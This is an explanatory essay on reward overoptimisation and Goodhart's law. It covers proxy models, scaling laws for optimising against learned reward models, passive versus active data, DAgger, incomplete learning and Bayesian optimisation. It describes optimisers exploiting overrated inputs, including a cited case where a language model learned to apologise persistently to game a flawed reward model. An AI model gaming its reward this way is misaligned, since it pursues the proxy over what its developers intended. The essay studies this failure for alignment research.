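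*Pessimism* means scoring each input by the lowest true value that is plausible given the data. Suppose the grower with a thousand records between 0 and 20 grams fits a curve with a squared term, and the curve happens to match the true one. To be cautious, the grower might subtract two standard errors from each prediction. The adjusted score is then highest at about 39 grams, which yields 5.1 kilograms. That is more than any neighbour's crop, but the best dose yields 7 kilograms, and the grower couldn't be sure of the extra 1.9.

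The method works only if the plausible values include the true one. A grower who considers only straight lines has a standard error of half a kilogram at 200 grams, subtracts one kilogram from a prediction of 20, and still buys the 200 grams. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that, for reward models fitted to comparisons, optimising the best-fitting model can fail where optimising a pessimistic one succeeds. The proof also requires data with adequate coverage.

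*Early stopping* halts the optimiser before it finishes. Karwowski and colleagues represent each possible behaviour as a point in a many-sided solid, whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The proxy is a direction in this space. The optimiser moves in that direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. With each turn, the proxy rises more slowly and the path gets further from the original direction, so the true reward is more likely to start falling.

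The stopping rule assumes that the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest rate. Going further would lower at least one reward within 30 degrees of the proxy, and that one might be the true reward.

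The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because most of the rewards within the angle would have kept rising. If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The team suggests estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which means the designer must again pay for labels.

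### Whether more data only move the edge

A finite dataset always has an edge when the range of possible inputs is unlimited, but the optimiser won't necessarily go there. If the grower has records from 0 to 200 grams, the fitted curve peaks near 100 grams and slopes down towards the new edge. Nobody knows what 300 grams would do, but optimising the proxy no longer leads there, so the extra data has fixed the failure as well as moving the edge.

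The failure continues only if the new proxy still scores some input beyond the new edge higher than the best input within it. Whether it does depends on the true value, the model and the range of inputs the optimiser can try. An optimiser that sets only a fertiliser dose has far fewer ways to find such an input than a program that can take millions of different actions.

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble in the second kind of case. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and fully optimises a proxy fixed in advance. To keep the average true value above a safe level s, the proxy must contain at least

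(1/p) · D(s ‖ b)

bits of information about the true value. Here p is the highest probability with which such an agent could bring about any one given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number b is roughly the true value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective, and D(s ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The reason for the factor 1/p is that identifying one safe outcome is no use if it turns out to be unattainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

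With s = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 billion comparisons. That number is huge but finite, so even this theorem does not show that the failure recurs for ever.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about another. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a value. The authors argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but they reach that conclusion for an extreme case and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. A learned proxy is useful only because it generalises, so this is the theorem's weakest point as an argument about data.

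More data may also push the edge out slowly. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Some of the argument's premises are therefore better supported than others. Finite data leave some values undetermined unless the designer labels every input or adds an assumption that the data cannot fully check. Nearly every learned proxy overrates some inputs, though a direct measurement of the true value or a sound lower bound on it does not. An optimiser reaches those inputs only if it draws far more candidates than there are labels or changes the distribution it draws from. The overrated inputs outscore the good ones only when the error has a heavy enough tail or depends on the true value in the wrong way. The claim that more data only move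 the same problem further out is empirical, and it can be false for fertiliser and true for a reward model.

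## What more passive data fixes and what it leaves

Whether more passive data fixes a proxy depends on why the proxy was wrong. The effect is easy to calculate with a simpler curve than the tomato grower's. Let the true value of an input x be 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when x = 2. The labelled points are evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 1, where the true value rises from 0 to 3, and the optimiser may choose any x from 0 to 10.

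### A curve with data only between 0 and 1

Suppose that the designer fits a straight line by least squares. As the number of points grows, the slope approaches the covariance of x with the true value divided by the variance of x, which is (3/12) / (1/12) = 3. The line also passes through the average point, which approaches (1/2, 5/3), so the fit approaches 3x + 1/6. Between 0 and 1, that line is never wrong by more than 1/6. But the optimiser chooses x = 10, where the line predicts about 30 and the true value is −60. More points don't correct this error, because the model class is wrong, but they do make the designer more confident in the fit.

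The extra points do help a designer who is willing to change the model. The line is too high at both ends of the data and too low in the middle, and with enough points this pattern stands out from the noise. Suppose that the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the designer adds a squared term. With n points, the standard error of its coefficient is about

0.5 × √(180/n) = 6.7/√n,

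where 1/180 is the part of the variance of x² that a straight line cannot account for. The true coefficient is −1. With 100 points the standard error is 0.67, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 7 per cent of the time. The fitted curve then bends upwards, and the optimiser chooses x = 10 again. With 1,000 points, this happens about once in a million datasets.

Even with the right sign, a curve that bends down too gently peaks too far out. The last column of this table gives the chance that the optimiser's choice is truly worse than x = 1, the best input within the range of the data:

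| Labelled points | Wrong sign | Optimiser chooses x = 10 | Choice is worse than x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 10% | 28% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | almost never | almost never | 0.06% |

Here the model class is right and the only problem is too few points, so more passive data can fix it. With 3,000 points, the optimiser nearly always makes a good choice near x = 2, even though no labelled point lies beyond x = 1.

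Suppose the true value follows the same curve up to x = 1.5 and is −10 beyond that. The labels between 0 and 1 don't change, so the fitted curve still peaks near x = 2, where it predicts 4. As with the tomato plants that die above 60 grams, more points in the observed range cannot reveal the change. They also make the failure more likely. With 100 points, the fitted peak is inaccurate enough to land at or below 1.5, and so avoid the drop by chance, about 23 per cent of the time. With 1,000 points, this happens only 1 per cent of the time.

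So collecting more labels between 0 and 1 can leave the failure unchanged, remove it or make it more certain. In reward models, all these causes may be present at once, and only experiments can show how much the extra data helps overall.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the true value changes under optimisation. In place of human judges, they used a *gold reward model*, a large model whose score counts as the true value. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They took pairs of answers from a language model and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

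Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model. The results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true value rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. Both depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. But both formulas are empirical fits without a derivation, and the reinforcement-learning one can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

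Both formulas have a peak whenever β is positive. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. A better proxy with the same α and half the β would have a peak twice as high, at four times the KL divergence. A peak at n = 100 would move to about n = 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so it moves out even faster as β shrinks. In both cases, the decline after the peak disappears only if β reaches zero.

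Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, as answers move away from the proxy's training data. They attribute only the gap between the initial slopes to regressional Goodhart, because it would not make the gold score fall on its own. This is an interpretation, since the experiments didn't separate the two effects. It fits the finding that β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, which they take as a sign that larger proxies are more robust.

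With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The team was surprised that larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data, and noted that some of their other internal results disagreed.

The improvement came from new comparisons, not longer training. A proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a held-out loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score.

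More data therefore raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues did not report that it removed the fall. Nor do their formulas predict how far a given number of extra comparisons will move the peak, because α and β followed a less regular pattern with data size than with model size. (They also extended the reinforcement-learning formula to repeated rounds of feedback.)

These results are hard to extrapolate to current systems. The main comparison of data sizes used a proxy with only 12 million parameters, which may have been too small to represent the gold model's preferences well. If so, some of the remaining fall would come from the wrong model class, and more data would not remove it. But the gold model was a neural network of the same general design as the proxies, so it may be easier to imitate than people are. The experiments also leave out any difference between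 what people choose and what they want.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

The closest modern follow-up, by Aouad and colleagues, covers a wider range of data sizes. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured how much best-of-n could raise the gold score at the best n.

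That peak gain rose steadily but slowly with the number of comparisons M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M accounted for only 57 per cent. The same slow pattern appeared when the team replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

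On the fitted curve, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A straight line in the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and on that line the second improvement would take 150 million. The first curve fitted the larger proxies better. On either curve, a developer who already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons can expect little improvement from doubling them.

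Their theoretical model gives a reason for the slow growth. It treats each possible answer as having its own true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others, so the expected value of any other answer is the average. The best use of the data is to pick the best answer in the comparisons. The highest of m independent normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. With m = 2M, that gives 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. These figures assume that every answer in the data suits the current prompt. If only a fraction p does, the number of useful answers falls to 2pM.

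Limiting the KL divergence to K nats also caps the gain, at √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data are. The lower of the two caps applies, so a developer with a small dataset gains nothing from a loose KL limit.

In this model, though, the true value need not fall. An ideal proxy gives every answer missing from the data an average score, so optimisation does not favour those answers, and the true value levels off once the data are used up. A real reward model may score unfamiliar answers far too high. The theorem explains why the peak rises slowly, but the fall after it depends on how the proxy generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

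The experiment has a similar gap, because its law describes the height of the peak but not the size of the fall after it. The search also stopped at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. If so, 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would probably have done much worse.

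### Millions of comparisons and the problem with held-out pairs

Much larger datasets exist, but most tests of them measure something else. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. They then tested the models on pairs in which one answer had a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a confident reply to the wrong question. The loss on these tests fell as a power law in the amount of training data. The team suggests that the weaknesses optimisers exploit in reward models may simply come from too little training data.

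That is the strongest recent case for passive data, but it rests on flaws that other researchers had thought of in advance, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever flaw a particular reward model still has. On tests of subjective preference, the loss showed no clear trend with more data. The team also used WorldPM in its own reinforcement learning and saw gains of 4 to 8 per cent on internal tests. Those gains are in the optimised language model, but the team only compared using WorldPM with not using it, and didn't vary the amount of data.

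A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can predict poorly how it behaves under optimisation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where an answer's true value is whether it is correct. For each model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and measured the area between the proxy-score and true-value curves, relative to the area under the true-value curve.

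A common kind of test checks whether a reward model scores a correct solution written by a person above a wrong one written by GPT-4. Scores on this test explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in overoptimisation between the reward models. One problem is that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by responding to length or style. A better test used three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models, and required each correct answer to score above all the incorrect ones. Scores on that test explained 94 per cent of the differences with one language model and 84 per cent with another.

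Held-out pairs are therefore informative when they resemble the answers the optimiser chooses between. Gao and colleagues likewise found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust to optimisation, and their held-out pairs came from the model they later optimised. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a fixed set of older answers may be misleading once reinforcement learning has changed the language model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different results after optimisation.

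*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained with it began to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. A mistake like this has almost no effect on the reward model's accuracy on held-out answers if few of them contain apologies.

Some large reward models hold up well over the range tested. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight of them, mostly on 26 million pairs. On five sets of questions with checkable answers, best-of-n generally found more correct answers as n increased, without reaching a peak. The one exception was the model with 1.7 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The team did not repeat the tests with models trained on smaller versions of the dataset, so it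 is unclear how much the amount of data contributed to these results.

Their other results suggest that the amount of data was not the main reason. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels did not improve the initial model's scores on standard benchmarks. Adding pairs with labels checked by people or language models kept improving the scores, and about 290,000 such pairs were enough for the model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of pairs that failed the checks also helped, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

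### More variety

If unseen regimes are the problem, a more varied dataset should help more than a larger one of the same kind. The evidence is mixed, partly because "varied" can mean several things.

Topic variety may matter less than expected. WorldPM compares a reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from all of Stack Exchange with one trained on pairs from its mathematics site alone. The two scored within 3 percentage points of each other on five general benchmarks, and the mathematics model was slightly ahead on two. But these benchmarks measure accuracy on held-out pairs, so the mathematics model might still fail sooner under optimisation.

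Adding answers from more models can even do harm. *More is Less* (2025) studied language models that learn safe behaviour directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. When the preferred and rejected answers came from several models, the trained model was more vulnerable to attempts to make it produce harmful answers. The likely reason is that it had learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by superficial differences between their sources. Neither matching the answers' lengths nor removing differences in relevance solved the problem.

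Choosing informative prompts worked better in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025). The researchers trained a language model on people's choices for only the 10 per cent of prompts where predicted preferences between possible answers varied most. It ended up better than a model trained on the full set was at its peak, which came after about 64 per cent of the data. They rightly evaluated the trained model itself, but used automated judges instead of people.

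### Designs with many variables

Some theorems describe how much passive data can achieve for learned scores in engineering and chemistry. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that a low average prediction error does not guarantee good designs, because the model must rank the best designs above the rest.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem by Balkanski and Singer that shows an extreme version of this problem. The theorem concerns a family of convex functions of n variables, with values from 0 to 1, and the goal is to find an input with a low value. Convex functions are bowl-shaped, with no false minima where a search could get stuck. A reasonable number of random samples is enough to predict these functions accurately on average, and an algorithm that can evaluate the function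 at any input can find the minimum efficiently.

Yet no algorithm can reliably find a good input from passive samples alone unless the number of samples grows faster than any power of n. With fewer samples, the value at the chosen input may be about 0.5 above the minimum, which is half the range. This holds for any sampling distribution.

The minimum depends on how the variables divide into hidden groups. For almost every input, the value barely depends on the crucial part of this division, so random samples contain almost no information about it. The model can therefore be nearly perfect on a random test set and still lack the information needed to find the minimum.

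In terms of the simple curve, the designer here knows the right class of functions and can sample anywhere in the allowed range. The designer lacks only enough points, but with many variables it may be impossible to collect enough. The theorem describes the worst case, using functions built to be difficult, and real design problems may have structure that makes them easier.

Qian and colleagues also proved that several standard search methods, including gradient descent on convex functions, succeed if the model is accurate at the points the search visits on its way to the answer. The model can be inaccurate elsewhere, and even on average. Passive data are sufficient if they happen to determine the values or slopes along that path.

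One method gets more out of a fixed dataset by linking old designs into sequences that look like the steps of a successful search, then training a generative model to continue them. On five standard design tasks, its average rank of 3.1 was the best among 25 methods. The old data evidently held information that other methods had missed, but rank does not measure how far the chosen designs still were from the best possible ones.

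## Why labelling the optimiser's own choices corrects overestimates

More passive data corrects whichever errors happen to lie near the new examples. A labelling loop labels the optimiser's choices, which tend to be overestimated because optimisation favours inputs the proxy overrates. If the proxy underrates an input, the optimiser doesn't choose it, so it isn't labelled and the error remains.

Suppose an engineer has three designs and can build and test one in each round:

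| Design | True value | Estimate at the start | Estimate after testing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The optimiser first picks C, which it estimates at 9, but the test gives a value of 2. Design A now has the highest estimate, 5. Its test confirms that value, so the loop picks A in every later round. The gap between prediction and outcome falls from 7 in the first round to zero in all later rounds, so the engineer has no sign that anything is wrong and never builds B, the best design. The process includes one bad trial, which is acceptable for a prototype but might not be for a drug.

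The same reasoning covers any finite list of designs, as long as the tests are exact and testing one design doesn't change the estimates of the others. Write V for the true value and U for the proxy's original score. The loop settles on a design a whose estimate is correct and at least as high as all the others. If the best design is b and nobody has tested it, then V(a) ≥ U(b), and so

V(b) − V(a) ≤ V(b) − U(b).

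The engineer therefore loses at most the amount by which the proxy underrated the best design. In the example, the loss is 1 and the underestimate is 2. If the proxy does not underrate the best design, the loop finds it (or one equally good), no matter how much the proxy overrates the others. Exploration bonuses rely on this by raising the scores of uncertain inputs.

The number of bad trials is not limited in the same way, because the engineer may have to test every design that the proxy scores above 5. Only one design does in this example, but a language model can produce more overrated answers than anyone could label. The loop can then succeed only if a label on one answer also corrects the scores of similar answers. Such generalisation can also create new overestimates, as it did for the tomato grower whose refitted curve led to a second dead plant.

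Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates the hot stove effect. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove avoids stoves, and so never learns that most of them are cold. Denrell and March proposed that this effect explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk.

The effect appears even when the labels are right on average. Suppose many growers each try one plant of a new tomato variety that is exactly as good as their usual one, and that yields have a standard deviation of half a kilogram. Half of the growers get a disappointing crop, on average 0.4 kilograms below the variety's true yield, and give the variety up. The other half get a good crop, on average 0.4 kilograms above the true yield, and plant the variety again. Averaging their two crops halves their average error to 0.2 kilograms.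 Across all the growers, the average estimate is now 0.1 kilograms too low. Denrell extended the theory in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to people who try a poor-looking option less often but don't abandon it.

### Two learners and one stream of data

In the Pong experiment by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, the passive feedback came from an unskilled player, so it was unclear whether better passive data would have been enough. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) removed that disadvantage by giving a passive learner exactly the data that an active learner was successfully using to learn the same game.

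Each agent had a network that predicted how much reward would follow each available action. The agent nearly always took the action with the highest prediction, so the network served as the proxy and the choice of action as the optimiser. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from the results. The passive agent had the same kind of network with different random starting weights, and it learned from the same batches of experience in the same order. It played only during tests.

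The team called this *tandem learning*, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same road but only the front one steers. The idea came from a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. The animal in control developed adequate vision, and the other did not.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well. The two networks' estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for the others. After 100 million steps, the networks ranked different actions first in more than 75 per cent of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and these overestimates grew as training continued.

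An active agent that overrates an action soon takes it, gets a poor result and learns from it. The passive agent overrates different actions, which the active agent may rarely or never try. The data then contain little to correct the mistake.

Even a small overestimate can do this damage if it ranks the wrong action first. The networks learned partly from targets that they computed from their own predictions, which can amplify an error. When the team gave the passive network the active network's targets instead, the passive network no longer overrated actions relative to the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games.

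More varied data helped to some extent. The agents normally learned from a store of the latest million steps, and giving the passive agent a larger store mostly delayed its failure. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took random actions more often, because the data then included more of the actions that the active agent would otherwise have avoided. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier obtained strong results from passive training on a full record of 200 million steps, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of the record explains the difference. Passive data can therefore be enough, but a learner may fail on a dataset that was enough for another of the same design.

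Some tests began with an agent that already played well. The team copied it and stopped training the original, which kept playing while the copy learned from that play. Although the copy started out identical to the player producing its data, its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse happened even when the copy's only task was to predict the total reward that had followed each action. The copy predicted this accurately for the original's usual actions, but it made large errors on actions the original rarely took, and sometimes overrated them. Testing its predictions on more of the original's games would have revealed very little of the problem.

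Taking 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data from its own games greatly reduced the performance gap between the two agents, and taking half removed it.

### How much of the data must be the learner's own

Later experiments have confirmed that passive learners do worse, but how much of their training data they need to collect themselves varies. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the tandem experiment on Atari games, and the passive agent again tended to do worse. Its network also collapsed to a lower rank, meaning its internal features varied in fewer independent directions.

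*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agents then practise in this simulation instead of the real environment. This closely matches extremal Goodhart, because the agents optimise their behaviour against a learned model and can exploit its mistakes.

Across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, passive agents, which learned only from another agent's data, generally did worse than the active agents that had collected it. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The typical place on its route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for the two kinds of passive agent. The passive agents had therefore gone to places where the world model had far fewer training examples.

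A passive agent generally matched the active agent when it collected 10 per cent of its data itself. The team also tried having the agent collect data only when the world model's error on the agent's own behaviour exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored data. This gave similar results with an average of 5.67 per cent self-collected data. That figure leaves out the test runs needed to measure the error, so the actual amount of interaction was higher.

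Data from an agent that had explored widely also helped the passive learners, although on hard tasks pure exploration produced too much irrelevant experience. Training on expert behaviour alone produced worse performance than training on a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Experts rarely enter the situations that a learner reaches by mistake.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that 10 per cent can be far too small a share of the training data for an agent to produce itself. They trained groups of ten agents on 55 Atari games. Each agent produced a tenth of the data, and all ten learned from the whole collection. In most games, the individual agents did considerably worse than a single agent that had produced the same total amount of data by itself.

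To find the cause, the team ran a tandem experiment in which the passive agent produced 10 per cent of the shared data. The passive agent still did much worse than the active one, by about as much as the members of a group fell short of a single agent. This fits the original experiment, where 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's own data narrowed the gap without closing it, but it rules out any fixed percentage as a general remedy. Storing more data did not consistently help either.

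These percentages also represent many steps, since ten per cent of a 200-million-step run is 20 million. An Atari game supplies the reward for each step automatically, but a person would have to judge every answer from a language model.

### Asking an expert about the learner's mistakes

Robotics researchers had already run into the same problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a labelling loop called DAgger (“dataset aggregation”). The program first learns from a record of the expert at work. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation the program reached with the right action. The program learns from all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats.

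Their theory shows why the source of the situations matters. Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and that the program picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert reaches. The chance that it makes a mistake during the task is up to about Tε, and one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it fails at every remaining step. The extra loss can therefore be as high as T²ε, and in some known examples it does grow that fast.

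DAgger instead controls the error in situations that the program itself reaches. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the programs it has produced satisfies

cost of program ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate of the best single program available, averaged over the situations visited in all rounds. With T = 1,000, ε = 1/10,000 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 100 under the first bound and at most 0.5 plus the constant under the second.

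The guarantee holds only if some single program does well in all the situations visited, and the proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally lack. Mistakes must also be recoverable. An expert cannot save a car that has already driven off a cliff, so in such cases u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the first one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A program trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off. More expert laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of labels per round, the program almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

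In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Programs trained only on its games often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert never reached. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and the programs learned to escape from them.

The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program used its guess at each letter to help read the next one. Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Only a small part of each input depended on the program's earlier guesses, so its mistakes did not make the inputs very different from the training data.

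DAgger avoids the engineer's problem with design B because its expert names the right action, even if the program would never have tried it. The equivalent for the engineer would be an adviser who sees the choice of C and recommends B. Testing or rating only the optimiser's choices cannot correct an underestimate of an option the optimiser never chose.

### When the loop settles on a wrong answer

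Economists and statisticians have studied this failure since the 1970s, often using the example of a seller looking for the best price for a product. After each period, the seller fits a line to the sales so far, sets the price that would be best if that line were correct, and repeats. This is *certainty-equivalence* control, which means acting as though the current estimate were exact.

Suppose the shop sells 10 − p units at a price of p. Revenue is then p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5, where it is 25. Random variation in early sales leads the seller to fit the line 4 − p/4 instead. The best price under that line is 8, with predicted sales of 2 and revenue of 16. The seller charges 8 and does sell 2 units on average. Further sales at that price confirm the height of the line there but give no information about its slope. The line predicts revenue of only 13.75 at a price of 5,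 so the seller never tries that price.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, point out that there are infinitely many such false lines, each confirmed by sales at the price it recommends. The seller's mistake is like the engineer's, except that it can survive any number of labels on the chosen price.

Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a similar rule for steering an output towards a fixed target and concluded that it converges to the right setting. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that it can instead settle on a wrong one with positive probability. den Boer and Zwart extended the proof to pricing, where the price can stick at the highest level the seller allows, although the best price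 is lower. They proved only that this has a positive probability, which may be very small, but their simulations suggest that the price can also settle elsewhere and practically never settles on the best value.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, showed that the problem, which they call *incomplete learning*, does not depend on such limits. In their simulation, an operator chooses an input x and observes 2.5x plus noise, without knowing the factor 2.5. The operator always sets x to 1 less than the current estimate of the factor. If the estimate reaches 1, x is 0 and the operator observes only noise, whatever the factor is. Near that point, each observation is nearly useless, so the estimate hardly moves. In 20 per cent of 2,000 runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 rounds.

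The result requires an estimate at which learning stops. Keskin and Zeevi proved that if the range of possible estimates does not include one, this operator learns the true factor. They also proved that fitting only a suitably chosen window of recent observations can prevent incomplete learning. Discarding some old observations can be better than keeping them all, because old observations help to keep a wrong estimate in place.

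*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a general condition under which a loop that always picks the top-scoring option gets stuck. The condition applies when tests are noisy and there are finitely many possibilities for the options' true values. A *decoy* is a possibility in which an inferior option keeps its real value but is the best option. In the three-design example, true values of 5, 4 and 2 would be a decoy, because A would be the best design and still be worth 5. If the engineer knew that one of the designs was worth at least 6, they could tell from A's value of 5 that A was not the best.

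If no decoy exists, the loop's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If one exists and the loop starts by testing each option once, it has a positive chance, again possibly tiny, of choosing the inferior option forever. In several standard kinds of problem, including those where an option's value depends linearly on its features, nearly every case has a decoy.

Changing circumstances can supply the missing variety. Slivkins and colleagues found that the same simple loop works in some problems where the situation varies enough from round to round and the value follows a formula with a few unknown numbers. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes a related result for shops with limited stock. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a slightly modified version of the seller's rule tries enough different prices to learn. The paper itself studies an online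 retailer that bids for advertisements. If its estimates lead it to bid zero, the retailer learns nothing about clicks until it makes a positive bid.

When circumstances don't vary the prices enough, the seller can vary them deliberately. den Boer and Zwart's rule forbids prices within a certain distance of the average past price, and this distance shrinks over time. The seller's estimates then converge to the truth, and the total revenue lost over T periods grows slightly faster than √T. The average loss per period therefore shrinks towards zero, but the seller has to keep charging prices that look slightly wrong.

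## Bayesian optimisation and active learning

*Bayesian optimisation* directs exploration more precisely than den Boer and Zwart's pricing rule. It calculates how far each estimate might plausibly be from the true value, and identifies the inputs that could still be the best.

After the engineer tests design C, design A has a confirmed value of 5 and the untested design B has an estimated value of 4. If B's width is 3, B could be worth as much as 7, so the engineer tests it and finds that its true value is 6. If the width is 0.5, B seems to be worth at most 4.5, and the engineer never builds it. The method therefore depends on getting the widths right.

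### A mean and a width from a few labels

The usual source of widths is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the true values at all inputs as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. Before seeing any labels, the designer chooses a prior mean and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the true values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

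Here s is the prior standard deviation. The *length-scale* ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar values.

Suppose the tomato grower has no records and expects about 4 kilograms from any dose, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms and a length-scale of 40 grams. The first plant gets 40 grams and yields 5.2 kilograms, which is 1.2 above the prior mean. Ignoring variation between plants, and writing r for the correlation between a new dose and the tested one, the grower's estimate for the new dose becomes

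mean = 4 + 1.2r, standard deviation = 2√(1 − r²).

Close to 40 grams, r is almost 1, so the estimate is near 5.2 and the uncertainty is small. At 200 grams, r is almost 0, so the estimate is still the prior one.

With many noisy labels, the same calculation uses matrices. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give it for a prior mean of zero:

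μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

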